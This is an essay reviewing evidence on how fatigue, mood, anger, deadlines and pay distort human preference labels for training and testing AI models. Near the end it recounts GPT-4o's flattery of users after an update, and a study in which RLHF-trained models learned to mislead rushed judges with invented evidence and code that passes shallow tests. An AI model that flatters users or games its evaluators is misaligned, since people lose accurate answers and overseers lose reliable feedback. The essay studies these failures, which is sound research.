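Even a narrow rule is open to abuse. A company that wanted a cheerful model could declare labels from irritated raters suspect and conclude from the rest that people like cheerfulness. Bernheim and Rangel show that deleting choices can make their unambiguous ranking more definite but never less so, and they concede that any behaviour looks coherent if the analyst deletes enough choices. A more definite or coherent result is therefore no evidence that the deletions were right. A developer can partly guard against this by fixing the rule before seeing which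 replies the labels favour, and by relying on evidence unrelated to which reply the rater picked.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest treating choices in doubtful cases as provisionally suspect and checking whether the conclusion changes when they are left out. In the earlier example, where 70 per cent of rested raters and 60 per cent of tired ones preferred the blunt reply, that reply wins with or without the tired raters' labels. But suppose that, on another pair, 55 of 100 rested raters prefer the blunt reply and only 35 of 100 tired ones do. The blunt reply then loses with 45 per cent if the developer counts every label, but wins with 55 per cent if the developer leaves out the tired raters' labels. In that case, the developer has to find out whether the tired raters missed something or noticed something the rested raters didn't.

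## What fatigue does to labels

Some of the best evidence on tired raters comes from search engines, which relied on paid human judgments long before chatbots did. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, judges read a query and a web page and rate the page as bad, fair, good, excellent or perfect. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) converted several hundred thousand of these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and looked at when the judges gave them. Microsoft trained and tested the judges, kept auditing their work and paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to rush.

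### Long sessions and late nights at Bing

Thomas and colleagues found that judges rating web pages gave their lowest scores between 2 and 6 a.m. The average for each hour of the judges' day ranged from 3.79 points below the overall mean to 2.71 above it. The day of the week mattered less, with averages from 1.02 points below the mean to 1.22 above, and the pattern varied by country. American judges were more generous at weekends, and Spanish judges were harsh on Mondays. The differences remained after the researchers allowed for each judge's usual generosity, so they don't just reflect stricter people working at night.

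Shifts of this size matter because two versions of a search engine usually differ by a few points at most. If judges rate the old version's pages before dawn and the new version's at lunchtime, the new version may score higher just because of the time of day. This could easily happen by accident when a company adds a new version to a test after judges have scored the old one.

Thomas and colleagues also looked at how ratings changed over a session, which they defined as a string of ratings with no gap longer than an hour. Within a session, scores rose by about 1.09 points an hour, so three hours of work could raise them as much as a real improvement to the search engine. Consecutive ratings also became more alike, and judges spent about 0.16 seconds less on each successive label. The researchers think mental fatigue is the most likely explanation. Judges are supposed to check several things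 besides a page's topic, such as the expertise behind it, and a tired judge may find it easier to assume that the page is good enough. The researchers admit that the layout of the buttons may also have made good scores easier to click.

During the day, scores rose as a session went on, most steeply at about 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., but overnight they fell the longer a judge worked. A developer who corrected for fatigue by subtracting a point for every hour worked would improve some daytime labels but make the overnight ones worse. Fatigue may not be the only cause of the overnight fall, since Thomas and colleagues also suggest daily mood as an explanation for the hourly pattern.

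In April 2021, one of Bing's quality measures, which normally moved by about 0.1 points from day to day, dropped by almost 1.5 points nearly overnight. The drop came mostly from judges in a few countries, and a major religious festival had just begun in several of them. Thomas and colleagues suspect that fasting and disrupted routines had left the judges tired or hungry, but couldn't interview them to check. When Microsoft collected new labels, the measure returned to normal. Anyone who had run an experiment that week might have wrongly concluded that the search engine had got worse.

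### Weeks of the same task

Judgments may also become less reliable over weeks or months. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, mostly as positive, negative or neutral, in seven batches between March and May. The students' agreement fell from 92 in the first batch to 60 in the last, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The average number of identical labels in a row also grew, from about 1.4 or 1.5 during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, although the trend was consistent for only two of the students.

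The late runs are only slightly longer than chance would produce, which weakens the case for reading them as a sign of "autopilot", as Abdulmumin and colleagues do. Given the mix of labels in the finished dataset, a careful student reading tweets in random order would produce runs of about 1.6 by chance.

The time between the students' labels predicted agreement better than any other measured factor. Agreement was 98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, and 65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. The later batches coincided with tests and coursework deadlines, and the students spread them over many more days. Fatigue, exam pressure and slowly drifting standards could each explain this pattern, and data from only three people can't separate them.

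A much larger study found almost no decline. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) followed people who described and checked images on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, over periods of three to nine months. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy in describing images fell from 97.9 per cent at the start to 96.6 per cent at the end. Accuracy in checking others' answers rose from 88.1 to 89.0 per cent, while the time per check fell by about a quarter. Bing's judges also got faster, and Thomas and colleagues took this as a sign of falling effort because the judges' scores were converging too. On Mechanical Turk accuracy held up, so practice is the better explanation for the increase in speed there, and speeding up alone is poor evidence of fatigue.

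The two results conflict less than they seem to. Hata and colleagues compared the beginning and end of a worker's whole time on a task, which could be months apart, rather than the first and last hours of one sitting. Their workers could also stop whenever they liked, so they could avoid labeling while tired. Raters who must meet a quota by a deadline have less freedom to stop.

People who do badly may also leave, so the average among those who stay looks steady. Hata and colleagues saw this in a follow-up experiment that randomly assigned workers a strict or a lenient standard for accepting their work. The strict standard didn't make workers more accurate. But of the 267 who faced it and could see their own rating, 200 stopped once that rating fell below the required 96 per cent.

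Accuracy on Mechanical Turk probably held steady mainly because of the task. One of the checks asked whether "the zebras have stripes" was a correct description of part of a picture, and a tired person can still get that right. Effort did slip a little in ways the accuracy score didn't measure. Workers' descriptions became more repetitive, and about 7 per cent of the people writing them settled into stock phrases that would fit almost any image. Deciding how much comfort a man with an overdue tax return needs is more like writing a good description than checking one, so the steady accuracy is limited reassurance about preference labels.

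### Parole judges and triage nurses

Many people know of decision fatigue from a study of Israeli parole hearings. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65 per cent of the time at the start of a session and almost never by the end, and the rate returned to about 65 per cent after a food break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that the judges grew mentally tired and defaulted to the easier choice of refusing. Refusals took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 minutes for favourable rulings.

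If preference labels changed this much in a few hours, that would be a strong reason to discount them. But the order of the hearings may explain part of the drop. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and reported that prisoners without lawyers, who were less likely to get parole, usually came last in a session (recounted in Glöckner, 2016, *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*). Danziger and colleagues replied that the drop remained when they allowed for legal representation.

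Glöckner objects that an unbiased judge could produce a similar pattern. He simulated a judge who decides every case on its merits but won't start a long one just before a break. Because favourable rulings take longer, the cases that fit into the last few minutes are mostly refusals, and the postponed case opens the next session. In the simulation, the share of favourable rulings fell from about 45 per cent to nearly zero without any fatigue. Glöckner doesn't think this explains the whole pattern, and estimates that it could account for a drop of 15 to 45 percentage points.

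Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, studied 804 newly collected rulings from the same parole system. They found a smaller decline, from about 60 per cent to about 30. The decline persisted when they accounted for lawyers, and they saw little sign that judges were managing their time as Glöckner proposed. Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study, so this wasn't a fully independent check. The study did not determine whether the cause was mental fatigue, hunger or mood.

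Decision fatigue can be used to explain many different patterns. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, used it to explain why a bank's staff approved fewer loans around midday than early or late in the working day. Others have used it to explain why doctors prescribe more antibiotics and recommend less surgery later in the day. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, complain that researchers seldom make clear predictions beforehand, and that almost any pattern is easy to explain afterwards.

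Andersson and colleagues studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs care. They fixed their predictions and methods before seeing the data. In the early afternoon, nurses who had been working for about six and a half hours took calls from the same queue as colleagues who had been working for about half an hour. The researchers predicted that the tired nurses would rate callers as more urgent and would more often choose their own usual rating. They found no good evidence of either, and calculated that the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had one.

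The raw figures would have led to a different conclusion, probably because people who ring at midnight have different problems from those who ring in the morning. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 15 per cent of callers at around 8 a.m. and 21 per cent at around midnight. Bing's hourly figures could have a similar weakness, since the mix of pages waiting for a judge may differ between 3 a.m. and noon.

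Even so, the nurses' results don't rule out an effect large enough to matter for labels. Tired nurses rated urgency 0.07 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. That equals 1.8 points on a 100-point scale, with a plausible range from about zero to 3.6, and differences of that size can decide a comparison between search engines. The 22-to-1 figure also partly reflects the alternative that Andersson and colleagues tested, which allowed for enormous effects and so made a small one look like none. Their study is good evidence against an effect like the parole result, but much weaker evidence against a drift like Bing's.

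### The willpower theory

Danziger and colleagues drew on the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control uses up a limited resource. People who have just exerted self-control should therefore do worse on the next task that needs it. Hundreds of experiments seemed to support this, but researchers later began to suspect that journals had mostly published the experiments that found the effect.

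Large repeat experiments then found little effect. *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) pooled 23 laboratories and 2,141 people and put the effect at 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues found an effect of 0.06 across 36 laboratories and 3,531 people. If that figure is right, a "depleted" person would do worse than an undepleted one about 52 times in 100. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020) found a statistically significant effect across 12 laboratories, but it was only 0.10.

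Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the 36-laboratory test doesn't settle whether ego depletion exists. In an exploratory analysis, Vohs and colleagues found a larger effect among people who reported more fatigue, which may mean that the first task hadn't tired everyone. Still, these experiments are strong evidence against the idea that one demanding task drains a person's willpower for the next. They are much less relevant to a rater in the seventh hour of her shift, who may be tired in the ordinary sense whether or not willpower is a resource that can be used up.

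### Comparing two answers

Most of this evidence concerns people judging one thing at a time, whereas raters for chat models usually compare two replies. If a tired rater scores everything a point higher, both replies gain the point and she still chooses the same one.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that the same voters on the comparison site Arena became stricter over time, but their preferences between answers didn't change. The share of votes in which they found neither answer acceptable rose by about 1.9 percentage points a month. This shows that people's standards can change a lot without affecting their comparisons, although growing pickier over months isn't the same as getting tired.

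The narrowing of scores at Bing wouldn't cancel out in the same way. If a tired rater notices only half the usual difference between the two tax replies, the gap falls from 0.85 to about 0.42. She still favours the blunt reply, but the chance that she picks it falls from 70 per cent to about 60.

Tired raters might also rely more on where a reply appears. When experienced Bing judges compared two pages of search results, the page on the left gained about 2 per cent in preference. Thomas and colleagues thought this effect might be stronger in tired judges, but they didn't test this. If a developer randomly chooses which reply appears on the left, a habit of clicking left becomes random error.

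There appears to be no published experiment that deliberately tires people, or assigns them at random to long and short sessions, and then measures how their choices between language-model answers change. The closest studies only monitor fatigue or assume it:

- *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) tracked time and quality over long sessions for 15 professional annotators, but the experiment varied the labelling format, not the length of the session.
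- In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared 60 pairs of model-written stories while the researchers timed them to watch for fatigue. The fastest reader kept a steady pace throughout, but a steady pace doesn't show that a reader's taste stayed the same.
- *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a system that chooses annotators according to mood and fatigue. Its tests used simulated annotators, whose fatigue rose after a set number of labels because the researchers had programmed it to.

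Nobody knows whether tired raters prefer the soothing tax reply. The parole judges had an obvious easy option, refusing parole, and Bing's judges could assume that a page was adequate. A rater comparing two replies has no such default. She might favour the shorter one because it is quicker to read, or the longer one because it looks more thorough at a glance.

### Breaks and session limits

The evidence that breaks counter fatigue is thin. The most striking result is that parole judges became more lenient again after eating, but Glöckner's simulated judge also became more lenient after a break, simply because the postponed cases came first. Andersson and colleagues compared nurses' calls just before and just after breaks of 8 to 40 minutes, within busy stretches of work, and found no sign that the breaks changed the nurses' ratings.

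Letting raters decide when to rest may not be enough. Hata and colleagues cite earlier research in which people misjudged how much rest they needed and came back only partly recovered. However, the workers in their own study set their own hours and did well. Thomas and colleagues suggest that it may be worth limiting how many documents a judge labels per session or per day, but they don't propose a number and didn't test a limit.

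Some researchers already limit rating sessions to reduce fatigue. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), participants each rated model answers for about 60 hours over several weeks, with no more than 60 ratings in a session and breaks in between. The researchers also varied the order systematically so that any remaining fatigue would affect all the models equally. The limit of 60 seems to be a sensible guess, since the study didn't compare it with any other.

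Mixing the order keeps a comparison between two models fair, because neither has its answers judged mainly by tired people. It gives less protection in preference training, because if tired raters favour replies that are easy to read, that preference would affect the reward model whatever the order. A developer could test for this by randomly assigning raters to judge the same pairs at either the start or the end of a session. Thomas and colleagues recommend a similar test for search engines, in which judges label some documents at more than one time so that the company can measure the difference.

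## What mood and anger do to labels

Developers can see how long a session lasted, but not what mood the labeler was in. Researchers studying mood have to ask people how they feel or put them in a particular mood, and the two methods can produce opposite results.

### Cheerful workers

Qiu, Gadiraju and Bozzon (2020), in *Just the Right Mood for HIT!*, asked 600 Mechanical Turk workers to choose one of nine pictures to show their mood before starting a task. About 74 per cent chose a pleasant mood, such as cheerful or calm, and 23 per cent chose an unpleasant one, such as tense or bored. They reported that workers in pleasant moods did better work, by "over 20%". They also cite an earlier study by Zhuang and Gadiraju that linked workers' moods to their engagement with a task.

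That figure is the best case and is in percentage points. It comes from a task in which workers looked up a shop's star rating on Google Maps and gave their answers to a chatbot. Workers in pleasant moods got 68 per cent right with an enthusiastic chatbot and 63 per cent with a more polite one, while workers in unpleasant moods got 46 and 43 per cent. The researchers also tested three other tasks but reported no other significant differences in accuracy between moods. One of those tasks, judging whether a shop review was positive or negative, is the closest of the four to giving a preference label.

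The chatbot may have caused much of the problem. Workers in bad moods got 76 per cent right when they looked up ratings on an ordinary web page, more than cheerful workers got with either chatbot. Each version of each task had only 50 workers, so each of these bad-mood averages probably rests on about a dozen people. Workers in bad moods also did not always put in less effort. When the polite chatbot asked for judgments of reviews, workers in unpleasant moods answered about 11 optional questions on average, compared with 7 for those in pleasant moods.

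Even a large and reliable gap wouldn't show that bad moods make people less accurate, because Qiu and colleagues recorded moods without changing them. Someone who badly needs the money, for instance, may be both gloomier and more hurried than someone working for fun. *Affect and creative performance on crowdsourcing platforms* (2013) shows that reported mood can be misleading. Across three experiments, workers primed to feel happy did better on creative tasks, while workers who reported feeling happy did worse. A developer who asked raters how they felt and discounted the gloomy ones would be relying on reported mood, and might favour the wrong people on creative tasks.

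An experiment that put randomly chosen raters in a bad mood would be more informative, but Qiu and colleagues thought it unethical to do that to workers. Psychologists have been more willing to do it to volunteers and students, so most of the evidence on anger comes from laboratories.

### Anger that carries over

Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998), in *Sober Second Thought*, showed some people a video designed to make them angry and others a neutral one. Then, in what appeared to be a separate study, everyone read fictional cases in which one person's conduct had harmed another, and decided how responsible the defendant was and how severe the punishment should be. In one case, a foreman notices that a safety guard is badly attached but leaves it until the end of the day to keep the assembly line running, and a worker loses two fingers.

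The angering video had nothing to do with Joe, but people who had seen it considered fewer of the facts when judging defendants like him, and their anger had a stronger influence on how much blame and punishment they assigned. This was true in all four cases, which differed in the kind of harm and in how deliberate the conduct was.

Lerner and colleagues also made some people accountable for their judgments and left others anonymous. Accountable people weighed the facts in a more complex way, and less of their anger carried over into their judgments. A developer could make every rater accountable without knowing which ones were angry, for instance by asking raters to explain a random sample of their choices. But if raters know which answers the reviewers like, they may choose those, and the developer will have replaced the effect of anger with the preferences of his own staff.

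A follow-up experiment suggests that how angry people are doesn't reliably predict how their anger affects their judgments. In *Rage and reason*, Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) showed three groups of students a film clip of a man beating up a helpless teenager. They told one group that the man had been caught and properly punished, another that he had escaped punishment on a technicality, and the third nothing about his fate. A fourth group didn't see the clip. The three groups that saw it were about equally angry. All the students then judged the same four cases as in the 1998 study.

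Among the 29 students who believed the attacker had escaped punishment, the angrier ones were much harsher on Joe and the other defendants. Anger accounted for about half of the variation in harshness in that group, but for 3 per cent or less in each of the other two groups, who either thought justice had been done or hadn't heard either way. Those two groups still based punishment on how deliberate the harm seemed. In the first group, how deliberate it seemed no longer predicted punishment once the researchers allowed for anger.

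With only 29 people, the estimate of one half is very rough. Goldberg and colleagues also couldn't control how angry each student became, and irritable people may be more punitive anyway. But that tendency would probably have shown up in the other groups too, so the difference between groups is the stronger part of the result.

If the same is true of preference labels, a rater who is still furious with her brother after he has apologised may label as well as usual, while a colleague with a milder but unresolved grievance gives distorted labels. A developer who measured anger from raters' faces or typing would discount the first rater's labels instead of the second's.

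He would also need to know which reply an angry rater is more likely to choose. In the earlier example, the quarrel made the rater more sympathetic to the man with the overdue tax return. The experiments on blame suggest that she might instead think the delay was entirely his own fault and choose the blunt reply.

### Anger, fear and sadness

Anger and fear are both unpleasant, but they can push judgments in opposite directions. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that fearful people estimated risk pessimistically and preferred safer choices, while angry people estimated it optimistically and preferred riskier ones. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people.

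One explanation for how emotions affect judgment is that each emotion comes with its own way of interpreting events, which people then apply to unrelated matters. Lerner and Tiedens (2006) write in *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker* that angry people feel certain about what happened, hold another person responsible and believe they can do something about it. Fearful people feel uncertain and less in control. Sad people tend to blame circumstances.

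A developer who discounted all labels given in a "negative mood" would be grouping raters whose labels might shift in different directions. A frightened rater might exaggerate the danger of tax penalties. Lerner and Tiedens think angry people are optimistic about their own prospects but not about other people's, so an angry rater wouldn't necessarily play the danger down.

Their review also covers experiments in which angry people paid less attention to the quality of an argument and more to superficial cues. When people compare chatbot replies, these cues might include length, neat formatting or a confident tone. Higher stakes may not make people more careful. *The influence of incidental emotions on decision making*, a meta-analysis of 28 experiments on risky and uncertain choices, found that the effects of emotion were no different when the choices had financial consequences.

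Later tests of the theory have had mixed results. The meta-analysis found that different emotions had different effects, but these only partly matched the theory's predictions. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of Lerner and Keltner's experiments with 780 people, following a plan that reviewers had approved in advance. They confirmed the predictions about optimism in general, but not those about optimism over negative events or willingness to take risks.

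The replication also has limited relevance to feedback given in a passing mood. One of the reviews that Chambers (2024) published with *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework* describes it as a study of dispositional fear and anger, meaning how fearful or angry people generally are. A developer who discounted labels on that basis would be discounting people for their temperament.

### Feelings as information

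Mood might also affect labels more directly, if people judge things partly by how they feel and mistake the source of those feelings. A rater who feels low while reading a reply may conclude that the reply is poor.

The classic evidence comes from *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983). In one experiment, 61 students described a recent happy or sad event. In another, an interviewer telephoned people on sunny or rainy days. In both, people in a good mood said they were more satisfied with their lives overall. But when the researchers led people in a bad mood to attribute it to something temporary and irrelevant, such as the weather, their mood no longer lowered their ratings. The same prompt had no effect on people in a good mood, perhaps because people look for an explanation only when they feel bad.

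This would make bad moods easier to deal with than good ones. A developer could remind raters at the start of a shift that a bad morning has nothing to do with the replies. Raters in a bad mood might then correct for it, but those in a good mood would rate as before.

The weather result hasn't held up, however. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, cites an Australian survey with 90,000 responses and an American one with a million, and neither found that weather affected life satisfaction. He also finds the original effect implausibly large, because rain appeared to lower satisfaction by 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, while the gap between newly married and newly widowed people was about 1.5 in other research.

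Schwarz replied that the 1983 study was about how people explain their moods, not about weather, and that the large surveys didn't measure mood at all. Simonsohn agrees that the surveys don't refute the general theory. They do weaken one of the two experiments behind the idea that a simple reminder cancels a bad mood, so a developer should test such a reminder before relying on it.

### Anger at the answer

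The anger discussed so far has been incidental, but integral anger, which comes from the thing being judged, can have the opposite effect. Ferrer and Ellis (2021), in *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions*, combined eight experiments with a total of 5,336 people. They made people angry or afraid about something, then asked some about the risks of that thing and others about an unrelated risk. Anger made risks seem smaller when it was incidental and larger when it was integral. Even where both kinds of emotion worked in the same direction, the integral kind had the bigger effect.

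Applying the same correction to all angry feedback could make some labels worse, because it would treat a user's anger at a reply that caused problems as the same kind of error as a rater's anger at her brother. The user's anger may be a response to a real fault even if it is an overreaction.

The man who opened the penalty notice may also take his anger out on the chatbot's next answer. Goldberg and colleagues' account implies that this should be more likely if the wrong hasn't been corrected, so a prompt correction from the chatbot might protect his later ratings. But *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Vastfjall, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) notes that researchers have mostly studied integral and incidental emotion separately and know little about how they combine.

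None of these experiments asked people to choose between two chatbot replies. The closest proposal, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis that distressed raters favour validating replies, is still untested. Anger that makes a rater equally harsh on both replies may not change her choice, just as a tired rater's generosity may not. A thumbs-down rates a single reply, so the harshness directly affects the rating. On the evidence so far, incidental anger is probably a bigger problem for users' ratings than for paid comparisons, and a developer is much less likely to know the cause of a user's anger than a paid rater's.

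### What complaints teach a model

Research on users' complaints examines real feedback on real answers but provides little evidence about how the users felt. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) looked for feedback in users' messages to chatbots. Most of the negative feedback followed an unsatisfying answer, which suggests that users were usually reacting to the model rather than to a bad day.

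The complaints were less useful for training than this might suggest. A user can complain that an answer failed without saying what a good one would contain. Training on the complaints improved a model's score on MTBench, a test of conversational ability, but not on a harder benchmark. When a stronger model used the feedback to rewrite a weaker model's answers, the results weren't necessarily better than the answers the stronger model produced without the feedback.

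Users can also be dissatisfied with an answer because it is true. tianpan.co's *The Thumbs-Down on the Right Answer* (2026), a blog post that relies on examples rather than data, describes one user who gives a code reviewer a thumbs-down for finding a real bug, and another who gives one to a calendar assistant for correctly saying there is no free slot before Friday. The post argues that the button measures both how good an answer is and how welcome it is, and that training on it without separating the two will produce a model that hedges.

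OpenAI wrote in its account of the April 2025 update that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". This is a reason to keep complaints in the training data, and it fits the finding that most complaints follow unsatisfying answers. OpenAI's problems that spring came mainly from answers that users liked.

### Delight

Before releasing the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI tested it on a small number of them. These trials track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. The results looked good. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway, partly because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had used users' approval both to train the model and to test it, so the test was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to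 win approval.

The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, went further in a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. The episode shows that pleased users can be a poor guide to whether an answer is good. It doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data, because OpenAI hasn't said how much each of its changes contributed. OpenAI also didn't report what mood people were in when they pressed the button.

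Proposals to discount emotional feedback usually start with anger, and a rule that stopped there could make flattery worse. Suppose the soothing and blunt tax replies each receive 100 ratings. The soothing reply gets 60 thumbs-up, 50 of them from delighted users, and 40 thumbs-down, all from angry people who have since opened a penalty notice. The blunt reply gets 65 thumbs-up, 10 of them from delighted users, and 35 thumbs-down, 10 of them from angry ones. The approval rates then depend on whose ratings the developer discounts:

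| Weighting | Soothing reply | Blunt reply |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating counts equally | 60% | 65% |
| Angry ratings count half | 75% | 68% |
| Angry and delighted ratings count half | 64% | 67% |

Discounting only angry ratings puts the soothing reply ahead, because it removes much of the evidence that the reply did harm and leaves the delighted ratings at full weight. If most of the anger came instead from people who hated hearing about the penalty, the same discount would help the blunt, honest reply. OpenAI's remark about thumbs-down ratings suggests that angry ratings more often reflect a real fault, but the company has not published how often users mark down a correct answer.

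Lerner and Tiedens report that happy people, like angry ones, tend to rely on stereotypes and rules of thumb, while sad people often think more carefully. A developer who discounts labels from angry people because they tend to think less carefully would have the same reason to discount labels from happy people, and some reason to keep those from sad people.

Even if the developer treated the two alike, discounting only incidental emotion wouldn't be enough. A user who enjoys being told that his business plan is brilliant is responding to the answer itself, so his delight is integral and would count in full. His thumbs-up is good evidence that he liked the answer, but the developer needs another way to find out whether the plan is any good.

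## What time pressure and pay do to labels

The company that hires a rater may well require her to hurry, though nobody requires her to be tired or angry. The company can set how long she has for each comparison and what happens to her pay if she takes longer.

### Deadlines at work

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a September 2025 report by a union of Google workers (AWU-CWA) and an advocacy group (TechEquity), draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them. Of those surveyed, 69 per cent had to meet "average estimated times" for their tasks, and more than half of that group said the times were often too short to do the work accurately. More than 60 per cent skipped tasks or passed them on for this reason at least occasionally, and a third did so every week. If raters skip long tasks, the labels for long answers may come mainly from the raters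 most willing to skim.

In the interviews, a worker at the vendor Telus said they had five minutes to check a video that might last three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes would still earn only five minutes' pay. A former worker for the platform Outlier said they had five minutes to read, grade and comment on something the length of an essay. Other tasks expired after an hour, and a worker who hadn't finished earned nothing for that hour.

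All of this evidence is self-reported, and the survey spread through social media and workers' own networks, so it probably attracted people with complaints. Nobody compared the respondents' labels with labels from people who had more time. Most respondents also said they regularly got tasks they had too little training for, which could make a label worse just as easily as a short deadline could. The survey is good evidence that some raters work to deadlines they consider too short, but it can't show how those deadlines affect their labels.

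Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, recounting a Guardian investigation, describes a Google rater who felt pressure to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google replied that raters help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, a hurried label at Google would distort a test rather than a reward model. Misleading tests can still do harm. OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o partly because the test results looked good.

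### Rules applied in four seconds

Measuring the effect of haste itself requires rushing some people and not others. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, restate the results of a 2023 experiment that did this with judgments about rules. People read short cases and said whether somebody had broken a rule. One group had to answer within four seconds. The other had to wait 15 seconds and justify their answers in writing.

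A rule's wording and its purpose sometimes conflict. If a host bans shoes to keep the floor clean, a guest in brand-new shoes breaks only the wording, and a barefoot guest with filthy feet breaks only the purpose. In the slow group, breaking the wording raised the share of people who saw a violation by about 66 percentage points, and breaking the purpose raised it by 24. In the hurried group, the figures were 48 and 39. Hurried people still gave the wording more weight than the purpose, but the difference was much smaller.

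Raters work from written guidelines, so the same thing could happen to them. To protect users from wrong figures, a guideline might tell raters to mark down any tax answer that doesn't suggest checking the figures with the tax office. The blunt reply to the man with the overdue return leaves the suggestion out, but its figures are right. A hurried rater is more likely to let it pass than one with time to spare. This shift would be systematic, because the deadline pushes every rater the same way. But if the guideline was badly drafted, the hurried rater may come closer to what the developer meant.

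The experiment is an imperfect guide because its participants were members of the public judging rules they had just met. A rater who has applied the same guideline for months may need less time to apply it literally. Having to justify answers in writing may also have made the slow group stick to the wording. If so, asking raters for a sentence of explanation might achieve some of what a longer deadline would.

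Nunes and colleagues also gave such cases to language models, with a reminder either that they had only four seconds to answer or that they must reflect for 15. The reminder couldn't change how long a model spent. It didn't shift the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, but it shifted those of Claude 4.5 Haiku, a newer and smaller model, in the same direction as people's. A developer who replaces hurried raters with an AI judge should probably leave the raters' deadlines out of its instructions.

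### Taking the machine's word for it

Moderate time pressure doesn't always make people less accurate. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by working through a set of logical rules. In some rounds, a timer counted down from 60 seconds for each alien and turned red at zero, but people could carry on. People who worked without AI help took 41 seconds per alien with the timer and 63 without it. Their accuracy was practically the same, at 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the timer seems to have mainly cut time they didn't need.

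Swaroop and colleagues had an AI recommend the best medicine 60 per cent of the time and a worse or wrong one the rest. In a second experiment, with 316 people, some had a timer throughout and others had none. People who saw the recommendation before answering were significantly more likely to follow a wrong or second-best one if they had the timer. Among people with the timer, those who had to answer before seeing the recommendation relied on it less but took longer.

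A developer who shows raters an AI's opinion of the two replies could ask them to choose before they see it. But raters have to read the replies before choosing, and a confident reply also acts as advice. A rater with two minutes left will probably accept, without checking, the blunt reply's claim that the penalty grows every month.

RLHF can train models to give wrong answers that rushed judges accept. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people judge small language models' answers before and after RLHF. The judges had three minutes to check an answer about a passage several thousand words long, or ten minutes to check a program. After RLHF they approved more answers, although the models were correct hardly more often. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent in one version of the reading task and from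 30 to 48 per cent in the programming task.

In that version of the reading task, people judging the trained model's answers were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two options, even though they earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. The trained models had become better at inventing plausible evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. Their faulty programs were harder to read but could pass all of the three to five quick tests that a judge wrote. So hurried checking may add mistakes to the labels and also lead training to favour answers that get past whatever people have time to check.

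The deadline doesn't explain all of this, because the model learned to mislead from unhurried feedback. The reward model behind the 65 per cent figure came from people who had judged answers without a time limit. The judges who were misled had three minutes and used them up, which suggests that they wanted more. But Wen and colleagues had no group without a time limit, so nobody knows how many of those judges would have avoided the error with another ten minutes. The models were also small open ones, far weaker than those of 2026, so the percentages are out of date.

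### Paying by the task or by the hour

A rater who earns a fixed fee per label can double her hourly income by halving the time she spends on each one. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out that hourly pay should remove this temptation, but that a vendor may still set productivity quotas for hourly workers, as call centres do. By the Telus worker's account, the hourly wage stopped after five minutes on a task, which made it effectively a price per task. So Bing's judges may have felt rushed even though they were paid by the hour.

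Paying more doesn't reliably improve the quality of work. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) describes a study by Mason and Watts in which higher pay led people to complete more tasks, but not to do each one better. The paper's own experiments on Mechanical Turk suggest that whether higher pay improves quality depends on the task and on what workers think will happen if they do badly.

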